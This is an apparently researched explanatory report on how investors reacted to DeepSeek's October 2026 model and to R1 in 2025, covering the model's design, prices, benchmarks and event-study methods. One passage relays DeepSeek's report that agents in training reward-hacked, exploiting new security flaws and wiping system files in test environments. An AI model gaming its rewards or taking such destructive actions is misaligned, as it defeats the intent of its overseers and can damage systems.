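# How Silicon Valley and the markets reacted to DeepSeek's October 2026 model

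## What DeepSeek released in October 2026, and how to read a share-price reaction

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 on Saturday 17 October 2026. The language model costs very little to use, and anyone can download it. Its release revived an argument about whether American companies need to spend so much on building AI if good AI can be this cheap. That argument began in January 2025, when an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, set off a sharp fall in the shares of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips.

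Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with backing from the hedge fund High-Flyer, and for years the company turned outside investors away. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek冲刺IPO，“AI四小强”的估值都要重算了*, it accepted outside money in May 2026, raising about $7 billion at a valuation of about $52 billion. A further round of 100 billion yuan (well over $10 billion) closed in November. The investors included Tencent, China Mobile and the battery maker CATL, and Huxiu's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026) puts Liang's combined stake after the round at 75.31%. The company has reportedly hired a broker to prepare a listing in Shanghai, but its shares do not yet trade on an exchange.

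The October release was modest by DeepSeek's own description. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2026) promised "stronger benchmark performance, faster task completion, and shorter outputs than the previous version". Riley (2026) noted in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster* that the company called it a "minor update" on the model's download page. Prices did not change.

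V4.1-Flash-1017 is an open-weight model, which means DeepSeek publishes its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and other companies can sell access to theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private and charge for access. Providers of both kinds of model usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one.

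Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. A developer pays for the computing used in pretraining once per model, but the cost of inference grows with every user and every token.

### Why a Chinese model can move American shares

DeepSeek's own sales are too small to do American companies much direct harm. Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at 6.7 billion yuan, roughly a billion dollars. That figure understates how much people use its models, since other companies can run them without paying DeepSeek. But a share price depends on the profits that investors expect years ahead. For Nvidia and the large cloud companies, those expectations depend heavily on AI capital spending, which is spending on data centres, chips and other equipment for AI. A cheap and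 capable model is evidence about how much of that equipment the world will need and how much customers will pay for its output.

The evidence carries extra weight when it comes from China. US export controls, which require a government licence to supply certain technology abroad, restrict Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips. If a Chinese developer comes close to the best American models anyway, perhaps clever design can replace some of the hardware. Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, wrote that trillions of dollars might depend on whether it can, and quoted Sunil Tirumalai, a strategist at the bank UBS, on the question investors were starting to ask: "what happens if Chinese AI models become much better – and much cheaper?" DeepSeek's October announcement gives no information about the chips the company used, so it is unclear how far DeepSeek does without advanced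 ones.

Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until 19 November 2026, according to Huxiu, so it had no daily share price in October. Anyone who wants to know how investors reacted to the October model has to look instead at chipmakers, cloud companies and the firms that rent out data centres.

### The releases in order

DeepSeek keeps a dated list of its releases on its website. These are the entries that matter most for the reactions of investors:

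| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | A reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 Preview | The first public versions of V4-Pro and V4-Flash |
| 13 August 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro GA | The general release of the larger V4 model |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | The smallest model in a new family |
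| 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | An update of the September model |

DeepSeek (2026) introduced the V4 series in April with a release named "Preview". The company did not use that word for its October model.

### How October's press described it

Talk of a rattled Silicon Valley did reappear in October, but it described the reaction to R1, the model DeepSeek released in early 2025. In *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, published in the technology magazine Gizmodo on 20 October, Wright (2026) wrote that DeepSeek had "badly rattled Silicon Valley" with R1. Wright also wrote that the company was now "tightening the thumbscrews" on OpenAI and Anthropic, in this case by giving away the software it uses for inference. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) had opened with much the same phrase in April, and there too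 "rattling Silicon Valley" referred to R1.

Some of the October coverage was excited. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* described the update as "making a big splash" because it had moved closer to frontier models, the most capable ones available. The economist Dean Baker, who already expected a crash, went further on Monday 19 October, the first trading day after the release. In *Is CoreWeave’s Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End*, Baker (2026) wrote that the previous week had been a minor earthquake for AI and forecast that DeepSeek's model "could mean an even bigger one this week".

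Other writers were calmer. Bloomberg's headline, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), kept to the company's own account. In the Tom's Hardware article *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, published on 23 October, Ferreira (2026) still rated frontier models "far more capable" but remarked that paying extra for them was fast becoming optional.

The October articles are mostly about prices and competition, and outright worry appears only in coverage of other months. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis of the April preview, research fellow Chris McGuire recalled that R1 had "stoked alarm" that China was catching up. Liu reported concern in Silicon Valley in July 2026 over Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The tone of the October articles is a poor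 guide to what investors did.

### Two arguments from the same cheap model

Investors can interpret a cheap model in two opposite ways. Both interpretations treat demand for chips as the number of tasks people give to AI multiplied by the computing each task needs.

Pessimists reason that if a model needs less computing per task, the world needs fewer chips, and companies that have ordered a great many have overspent. Investors reasoned this way after R1, when, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek unveils update to R1 model*, they questioned whether leading firms would still have to spend so much to build AI services. In July, IANS's *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026) reported a related warning from Christopher Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies. He said cheap Chinese models could destroy a great deal of capital in the US stock market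 once investors began to doubt the returns on American AI spending. By 13 October, four days before DeepSeek released its October update, warnings about overinvestment were growing louder on Wall Street, according to the Korean reporter 배 (2026). The headline of that article, *美 AI 투자, '제2의 서브프라임' 경고…中 저가 모델의 역습*, raises the prospect of a second subprime crisis.

Optimists concentrate on the number of tasks. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a month, each taking ten seconds of a chip's time, and a new model cuts that to two seconds. If the company changes nothing else, it needs a fifth of the chips. But at the lower price it may find work for AI that was not worth paying for before. At five million tasks a month it needs as many chips as it did at the start, and beyond that it needs more. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more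 efficient steam engines would raise Britain's consumption of coal.

There was some support for this view soon after R1. According to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Debuts Upgrade to AI Model That Improves Reasoning and Coding*, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence concluded that AI investment by companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would grow faster than previously forecast, with more of the money going to inference. R1 had turned attention to reasoning models, which use more computing for each answer. AI agents also increase demand for computing because they carry out long tasks in many steps. In July 2026, Liu found analysts who also expected this demand to keep rising after Kimi K3.

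The main question is how strongly use responds to price. Citing an index by the economist Ara Kharazian, Baker writes that spending on AI barely grew in August and September 2026. The number of tokens was still rising quickly, but the price per token was falling faster. Two months of one index is limited evidence. If the pattern is real, it partly supports both sides, because people use more AI when it gets cheaper, as the optimists expect, but the companies that sell it take in little more money.

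That possibility matters because demand for chips and revenue from AI can move in different directions. When a price falls because the model needs less computing, chipmakers have reason to worry. When it falls because a competitor accepts a thinner margin, each token takes as much computing as before, so rising use increases demand for chips, at least for a while. The lower price then hurts the companies that sell the tokens, and whoever has lent them money or leased them data centres. Baker's argument is mainly about this second case, and holds that American developers cannot meet trillions of dollars in lease commitments by selling cheap AI. It assumes that most customers will not pay for whatever advantage the frontier models keep, and only customers' behaviour can show whether that is true. A single share price does not show which case applies, and "AI shares" include both companies that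 a cheap model would hurt and companies that it would help.

### Measuring a reaction

A share that falls on the day after a release may have fallen anyway. The usual first correction is to remove the part of the move that the whole market explains. What remains is the abnormal return:

**abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)**

R is the share's return on the day, its percentage change in price, and Rₘ is the return of a broad market index such as the S&P 500. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return on days when the market does not move, and is usually close to zero. Analysts estimate both from a period of ordinary trading, often six months to a year, that ends before the event so that the event cannot affect the estimates.

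Suppose a chipmaker's shares have an alpha of 0.1% and a beta of 1.5. On the first trading day after a release, the market falls 2% and the shares fall 5%. The expected return was 0.1% + 1.5 × (−2%) = −2.9%, so the abnormal return is −5% − (−2.9%) = −2.1%. The market's decline explains more than half of the fall in the chipmaker's shares.

Whether an abnormal return of −2.1% is large depends on how much the share normally moves without news. If its abnormal returns on ordinary days roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, a drop at least this large happens about one day in seven with no special news. If the standard deviation is 0.5%, such a drop would be extraordinary. Technology shares tend to be volatile, so a small abnormal return in one company on one day proves very little.

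The method can also understate the effect of a release. The largest American AI companies make up a big part of the S&P 500, so bad news about AI pulls down the index too, and the formula then subtracts some of the effect it is meant to measure. If the release had caused the market's entire 2% fall in the example, its effect on the chipmaker would be −5.1% (the 5% fall plus the 0.1% gain expected in a flat market). Using an index that excludes technology companies or weights every company equally reduces the problem.

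The choice of day also needs care. New York's exchanges are closed at weekends, so the earliest response there to the model of Saturday 17 October came on Monday the 19th. Investors can also react late, as they did with R1, when Nvidia's large fall came a week after the release. They can also react early, and those who had studied V4.1-Flash in September had less to learn from an update of it. A window of several days catches more of these reactions but also includes more unrelated news. Analysts may also be tempted to pick the releases that came before a bad day, but with so many releases, some will precede a fall by chance. DeepSeek's list has six entries between R1 and the V4 preview alone, and *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China’s AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia count of 16 models released by leading Chinese developers in September 2026.

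Other news is the hardest problem in reading a share-price reaction, because no formula removes it, and October 2026 had plenty. Baker reports that in the week before the release, the interest rate on the long-term debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, passed 16%, and the yield on the debt of the software and cloud company Oracle rose above 8.5%. Shares in such companies were already falling before the model came out. Wright reports that on Monday 19 October the Trump administration banned federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's tools. Huxiu dates the ban to the day of the release, along with a report that DeepSeek planned to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. On either date, investors in New York had both the model and the ban to react to in the same trading session.

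These pieces of news could move share prices in different directions. A ban on DeepSeek is, if anything, mildly good for the American companies that compete with it. A plan to train on Huawei's chips is bad for Nvidia's hopes of selling in China, however cheap the new model may be. If Nvidia's shares fell that Monday, there could be several reasons, and if they didn't move, two opposing effects could have cancelled out.

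Comparing companies' share prices helps a little in telling whether investors were worried about credit or about cheap models. Worry about credit should hurt heavy borrowers such as CoreWeave and Oracle most and largely spare companies with plenty of cash, while worry about cheap models should hurt companies that sell expensive ones, whatever their debts. The two are still hard to separate, because a company that borrowed heavily to buy AI chips suffers in both cases.

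## The October model: how it works, what it costs and how it scores

V4.1-Flash-1017 has the same design as V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released five weeks earlier, and that design is a large part of why it is cheap to run. For now, V4.1-Flash is the company's main product. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reported that from 14 September DeepSeek would send every request for the larger V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash and bill it at the lower rate. This lasts until DeepSeek releases a V4.1-Pro, for which it gave no date.

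### A big model that does little work per token

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only a small fraction of them on each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design that divides most of the model into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF* reproduces DeepSeek's model card, the technical summary published with the parameters. According to the card, each expert layer uses six of 384 selectable experts per token, plus one more that processes every token.

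The model also uses less computation to read text than to write it. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through every layer, whether it comes from the user or from the model. DeepSeek has split V4.1-Flash's 40 layers into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. Tokens that the model reads pass through only the encoder, and the decoder later uses the encoder's final output to refer back to them. Tokens that the model writes pass through both. As a result, about 8 billion parameters are active for each token read and about 16 billion for each token written.

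DeepSeek (2026) gave the same three figures in its September announcement. The total can also be checked against vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with a popular free program, which lists the number of parameters in each part of the download. The parts add up to just under 553 billion, excluding two add-ons that DeepSeek leaves out of its count. One is a lookup table of about 197 billion parameters for short sequences of tokens. The other is a small drafting network that predicts the next five tokens at once, so that the main model can check several in one step and generate text faster.

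The previous model, V4-Flash, had 284 billion parameters and used 13 billion of them on every token. V4.1-Flash uses about 38% fewer parameters to read a token and about 23% more to write one.

### Compressing the model's memory

A language model writes one token at a time, basing each one on the text so far. To avoid reprocessing all of that text at every step, it stores intermediate results for each token it has already handled. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, or KV cache. In long sessions it can fill much of the fast, expensive memory attached to an AI chip.

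DeepSeek shrank the cache mainly by sharing it across layers. Only four of the 40 layers build a compressed record of the distant text, and the others read from those four. DeepSeek also trained the model to work with cached numbers of four bits each. Every layer still uses the latest 128 tokens in full detail. For earlier text, a small search component scores the compressed entries and passes on the 512 most relevant, which limits the computation needed for very long documents.

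The model card puts the resulting cache at 890 bytes per token. V4.1-Flash can handle up to about a million tokens at once, so the longest text it accepts needs:

**1,000,000 tokens × 890 bytes = 890,000,000 bytes, or about 0.89 GB**

That is about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed and, by DeepSeek's count, 1/437 of what its first model would have used. At the first model's rate, a million tokens would take about 389 GB, nearly three times the memory of one Nvidia H200 chip.

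In practice the cache takes up more room than this. On a server with four H200 chips, vLLM reports 38.5 GiB free on each chip for the cache, enough for about 20 million tokens, or roughly 2 GB per chip for every million tokens. The 890-byte figure leaves out the detailed record of the latest 128 tokens, and the software may store the rest less compactly than DeepSeek assumed. Even at 2 GB, the cache is small beside V4.1-Flash itself, which anyone can download but which takes up 511 GB. vLLM recommends at least 614 GB of chip memory to hold the whole model, or somewhat less if the big lookup table sits in the server's ordinary memory, so few people could run it at home.

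Coding agents benefit most from this design. An agent fixing a bug reads the project's files, runs a test, reads the result, changes a few lines and tries again. Each step is a new request that contains the instructions, the code and the record of earlier steps. The agent therefore rereads the same text many times, and it writes comparatively little. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps 500,000 tokens of context through 100 requests and so rereads 50 million tokens in all.

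With a smaller cache, a provider can fit more of these sessions on the same chips. Keeping them between requests is also more practical, because the new cache takes an eighth of the disk storage that the old one did. Memory savings this large also matter to investors in memory-chip makers.

### What changed in October

None of that was new in October. According to vLLM, the October version has the same architecture and settings as the September one, and only the parameter values differ. DeepSeek credits the update's gains in building whole software projects to "reinforcement learning with self-feedback". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. "Self-feedback" presumably means the model rates some of its own attempts, but DeepSeek does not describe the method in its announcement.

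The September version had already relied heavily on this kind of training. Its model card describes a standard recipe with no new algorithms and says the substantive changes were in the data, where DeepSeek used software to generate practice tasks for agents on a large scale. DeepSeek's technical report on that model also describes reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, according to Jonathan Kemper of the news site The Decoder, cited by The Next Web. Agents in training occasionally exploited newly published security flaws or wiped important system files in their test environments.

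### What it costs

DeepSeek's off-peak prices per million tokens are $0.15 for new input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and stored. All three prices double at peak times, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday. Those are office hours in China, with a break for lunch. An ordinary working day in New York or San Francisco is entirely off-peak.

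The table compares the cost of a hypothetical coding task at DeepSeek's off-peak rates and at the rates Franzen listed in September for Claude Opus 5, one of the American models in DeepSeek's comparison. In this task, an agent rereads 9.5 million cached tokens, reads 0.5 million new ones and writes 0.1 million.

| | Tokens | V4.1-Flash-1017, off-peak | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 9.5 million | × $0.003 = $0.0285 | × $0.50 = $4.75 |
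| New input | 0.5 million | × $0.15 = $0.075 | × $5 = $2.50 |
| Output | 0.1 million | × $0.60 = $0.06 | × $25 = $2.50 |
| **Total** | | **about $0.16** | **$9.75** |

Claude Opus 5 costs about 60 times as much as DeepSeek's model, or 30 times as much at DeepSeek's peak-hour prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at $0.40 for cached input, $4 for new input and $20 for output, would cost $7.80. The gap is widest for cached input, because DeepSeek charges 98% less for it than for new input, while Anthropic and OpenAI charge 90% less. Without caching, the same task would cost about $1.56 on DeepSeek's model and $52.50 on Claude Opus 5, or about 34 times as much.

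The example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens and finish the job equally well, and it ignores any charge for putting text into the cache. The first assumption probably makes DeepSeek's model look cheaper than it is, because it tends to write at length. But even if it needed 50% more tokens of every kind, its bill would be only about $0.25. Quality is a bigger uncertainty, since a failed attempt can waste programmer time worth far more than either bill.

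Claude Opus 5 is also an expensive model to compare with. Franzen's list includes OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 for new input and $1.20 for output, slightly less than DeepSeek's peak rates. One version of Meta's Muse Spark costs less than DeepSeek's off-peak rates. Huxiu argues that such list prices are misleading, because nearly all the tokens in agent work come from the cache and most foreign companies don't publish how often their models use it. It estimates that bills for two models with similar list prices can differ by a factor of ten.

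The Next Web reports that DeepSeek quadrupled its prices in August. The company then cut them when V4.1-Flash came out in September. Just before the cut, V4-Flash's off-peak rates were $0.007 for cached input, $0.22 for new input and $0.66 for output. Those rates fell by about 57%, 32% and 9%, respectively.

DeepSeek's prices could be low because the model needs less computing or because the company accepts a thin margin. The design could explain the two larger price cuts, since the cache takes a quarter of the memory and the model reads with fewer active parameters. The output cut is harder to explain, because V4.1-Flash uses more parameters to write each token than V4-Flash did. Faster drafting might account for it, or DeepSeek might be earning less per output token. DeepSeek says it is passing on savings from the new architecture, which is plausible for input, but it has not published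 its costs.

Prices did not change in October, but Huxiu reports that the average cost of an agent task fell from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 yuan (about 50 US cents to 20). No other report confirms those figures, and Huxiu does not describe the tasks. Shorter answers alone would hardly explain a 60% fall, since halving the output in the worked example would save only 18%. The agent would also have to take fewer steps, and so reread less, or get more of its input from the cache. Huxiu does mention fewer retries, fewer formatting errors and a cache that supplies close to 100% of the repeated text, so this explanation is reasonable, though the size of the saving is uncertain.

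### How it scores

The October version solves 77.0% of the tasks on DeepSWE 1.1, a software engineering test, compared with 74.2% for the September version. The table shows that score and two others alongside those of the American models in DeepSeek's September comparison. vLLM and Huxiu relayed the October scores, and the rest come from the model card.

| Test | V4.1-Flash | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
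|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a computer's command line) | 31.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions), without tools | 36.8 | 42.6 | 56.3 | 44.5 |

On DeepSWE, a cheap open-weight model scores higher than two expensive American ones, but its lead depends on the harness, the program that shows the model files and runs its commands. DeepSeek tested the September version with eight harness set-ups and got DeepSWE scores from 65.5 to 74.2. The comparison uses the highest score. The choice of harness changed the score about three times as much as the October update did.

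Harder tests also favour the American models. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, the September version scored 90.6 and both American models scored about 89, all so near the top of the scale that the test could hardly separate them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the October version beats GPT-5.6 Sol but is well behind Claude Opus 5. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* points out that DeepSeek's comparison left out GPT-6 Astra, a stronger American model that OpenAI had released a week earlier. Astra scores 57.9 on the same test by OpenAI's own measurement.

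Independent testers have scored DeepSeek's model lower than DeepSeek has, though they still rate it highly. Vals AI (2026), which tests models on professional and coding work, measured 74.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for the September version, 16 points below DeepSeek's figure. Vals AI used a lower reasoning setting, which would explain part of the gap. DeepSeek's own lowest score, across the harnesses it tested, was 84.1%. On Vals AI's combined index, the September version scored 57.9% and came 15th of 56 models, the highest place for any open-weight model and just ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It cost $0.30 per test, compared with $6.47 for Kimi K3.

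Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* scores the October version 45 on version 4.3.2 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work. That is the second-highest score among about 120 large open-weight models, whose median is 19. The ranking leaves out closed models such as Claude and GPT. Each task cost $0.26 on average. Artificial Analysis lists DeepSeek's peak prices, so the same work would probably cost about half as much off-peak.

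Huxiu groups the October version with the small American models, as a rival to Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It rates DeepSeek's model, at between $0.20 and $0.30 a task, as slightly better value than Haiku 5.5. The scores on the harder tests support that grouping better than the DeepSWE result does.

### Where it is weaker

The October version writes shorter answers than the September one but is still wordy. At its highest reasoning setting, it produced 210 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' index, against a median of 140 million for comparable models. It generates about 230 tokens a second, roughly three times the median, so it would finish in about half the time despite the extra text. Users can turn the reasoning down on a scale from 1 to 100. According to vLLM's summary of DeepSeek's technical report, settings of 60 to 80 keep most of the September version's accuracy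 and use well under half the tokens.

General reasoning remains a weakness of the model, though it may have improved. In vLLM's guide, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rises from 36.8 to 42.6, which is a larger gain than the one on DeepSWE but still leaves the model almost 14 points behind Claude Opus 5. Huxiu, however, concludes that this score did not noticeably improve and that the update was aimed at coding and agents.

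Factual knowledge is another weakness. Before the later stages of training, the September version answered 42.3% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, and the much larger V4-Pro answered 55.2%. Huxiu advises against using the October version for strict fact-checking, polished official documents or serious literary writing. In the technical report that Kemper read, DeepSeek concedes that V4.1-Flash lags behind the best closed models at reading complicated images.

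## January 2025: DeepSeek's R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value, which Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) called the largest one-day loss by any company in history. Investors blamed DeepSeek's R1 model, which had been available for a week, and were alarmed by a training-cost figure that was a month old.

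That figure came with V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. R1, the reasoning model, followed on 20 January 2025 and is the same size as V3. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from Italy's central bank, Taboga (2026) finds that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

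### Which shares fell

The heaviest losses that Monday were among companies that supply AI data centres with chips or electricity. The table combines figures from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025), Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025), and a Reuters report relayed by The Kashmir Monitor.

| Group | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chips | Marvell −19.1%, Broadcom −17.4%, Nvidia −17.0% |
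| Electricity | Vistra −28%, GE Vernova −21.5%, Constellation −20.8% |
| Cloud and AI developers | Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Meta +1.9% |
| Indexes | Nasdaq Composite −3.1%, S&P 500 −1.5%, Dow Jones +0.7% |

Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which build or run data centres full of Nvidia chips, each fell by at least 8.7%, according to NBC DFW. Trading outside AI was ordinary or good, and a version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally rose 0.1%.

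Shares in power companies fell because investors had expected data centres to need a great deal of electricity. Analysts at Evercore ISI, quoted by S&P Global, thought the sell-off had wiped out all the gains from that expectation, but said cheaper AI could spread faster and keep demand for power high (Good, 2025). Vistra's shares may also have fallen because Bank of America gave them a neutral rating that day, according to Market News.

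### How much of the fall was Nvidia's own

To estimate Nvidia's abnormal return, assume a beta of 2, a high value suited to a volatile chip share, and an alpha of zero. The S&P 500 fell 1.46%, so:

**−17.0% − (2 × −1.46%) = about −14.1%**

This understates the effect, because Nvidia was a large part of the index. According to ETF.com's *Nvidia Almost Single-Handedly Takes Down the S&P 500*, Nvidia made up 6.8% of the S&P 500 and caused about four-fifths of its decline. The other companies fell by only about 0.3% on average, weighted by size. Using that figure for the market gives an abnormal return of about −16.3%, and the equal-weighted index gives −17.2%. The choice of beta matters little because the rest of the market barely moved. Even if Nvidia's abnormal returns normally had a standard deviation of 3%, the smallest of these estimates would be nearly five times that.

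Several event studies cover more companies. The most detailed is *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper from Singapore Management University. It measures abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January, which are returns adjusted for market movements and for the effects of company size and of share price relative to company assets. Seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, and a wider group of computer and electronics makers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

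Zhao also found that, among companies that might use AI in their business, those that had mentioned generative AI in earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 did 1.2 percentage points better than those that had not. Zhao estimates the total gain at about $200 billion, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost in one day, and finds no reversal over the following month. This suggests that investors expected cheap AI to help its users as well as hurt its suppliers.

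Two smaller studies also report negative reactions. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) finds one among American semiconductor shares. In *Deepseek's Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers*, Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026) examined 11 large technology companies for ten days either side of R1's release and found negative abnormal returns throughout. R1 can hardly explain the negative returns before its release, so the results must also reflect other news or a flaw in the study's estimate of normal returns. Taboga reports unadjusted price changes and declines to treat them as the effect of R1, partly because companies were announcing their earnings at the time.

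### Why it took a week

New York's exchanges were closed on Monday 20 January, then traded for four days without a crash. *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, cites this delay and DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips to train its models as reasons to doubt that R1 caused the fall.

Investors may have reacted late because few had noticed R1 at first. Zhao found that American Google searches for DeepSeek rose all week and peaked on 28 January. On Sunday the 26th, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Taboga adds that prices moved after outside analyses and data on the app's popularity had circulated. The reported costs and scores came from DeepSeek itself, so it was reasonable to wait for others to try the model.

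An essay on why investors might bet against Nvidia also spread that weekend. Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, published the 12,000-word piece on Friday 24 January. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, a summary of a MarketWatch story, reports that Emanuel saw 35 people reading it the next day. Then the venture capitalists Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared it with their millions of followers.

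Emanuel's case in the essay was mostly about competition. *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison, 2025) summarises the advantages he says protect Nvidia, including its software and the fast connections between its chips. *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (Axios, 2025) reports that Emanuel used DeepSeek as proof that newcomers could compete in AI, at a time when Amazon and others were already designing their own chips. Axios also pointed out that small changes in assumptions about Nvidia's growth could cut its estimated value by a trillion dollars.

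A simplified calculation shows that Nvidia's shares could fall 17% without investors believing the company was in serious trouble. If a company's payouts grow at a constant rate forever, its value is next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate. With a required return of 10% and growth of 7%, the shares are worth about 33 times that payout. If expected growth falls to 6.4%, they are worth about 28 times the payout, a sixth less.

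The essay alone cannot explain Monday's fall in shares, though. Power companies fell as hard as chipmakers, even though data centres would still need electricity if Amazon's chips replaced Nvidia's. This suggests investors feared that AI would need less computing altogether, and DeepSeek is the most likely source of that fear.

### The $5.6 million figure

Much of that fear rested on one table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which lists the computing time for V3's training on Nvidia's H800 chips:

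| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would take about 57 days to supply that many hours.

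The report states that the total covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The total also includes no separate charge for staff or data collection, and it is for V3, while the model in the headlines was R1. DeepSeek later published a paper in *Nature* that put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, according to Taboga. Adding that to V3's cost gives about $5.9 million, which still excludes the earlier research.

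The omitted work can be large. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes some work of this kind for an open model of the same name. To choose one setting for one late stage of training, the model's developers ran four trials in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. The trials used nearly 37,000 chip-hours, over seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's later training.

Much of the coverage missed these limits. NBC Connecticut carried a CNBC report that contrasted DeepSeek's spending with "the billions Silicon Valley is spending". This compared one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute objected that such headlines misrepresented the figure. According to Huxiu's summary of an episode of the podcast *No Priors*, the investor Elad Gil also said the market had misread it. Huxiu's summary of the debate puts the real cost at perhaps several hundred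 million dollars, but that estimate covers much more than the figure in DeepSeek's table and does not contradict it.

The table itself looks credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported, and concludes that V3 does not break the known relationship between computing and model size.

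For a fairer comparison, Taboga cites Stanford's AI Index, which estimates that the computing used in training cost $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3's final run cost between a fourteenth and a thirty-fourth of those amounts. That is a big saving, but investors could not use it to measure directly how much computing the world would buy.

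### The H800

Nvidia made the H800, a weakened version of its H100, so that it could keep selling to China under US export controls. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls such chips "hobbled". Nvidia mainly slowed the links through which the chips exchange data, which hinders training because thousands of chips must constantly share their results. DeepSeek's engineers avoided much of the delay by scheduling the exchanges to run while the chips were calculating.

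Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the fall that critics of the export controls took this as evidence that the rules were failing or had even backfired. According to Huxiu, Palihapitiya made a related argument on the podcast *All-In*, saying that scarce chips had pushed Chinese researchers towards methods that well-funded American researchers had no pressing reason to try. But V3 still needed 2,048 Nvidia chips for nearly two months, and that number does not show how many others DeepSeek had for research.

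The same Fortune article described R1 as small enough to run on a laptop. That was true only of much smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The mistake made the threat to chip demand look greater than it was.

### How companies, investors and Washington responded

Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and an example of test-time scaling, which means using more computing power while a model is running to get better answers. This implied that reasoning models would need many Nvidia chips for inference even if they needed fewer for training.

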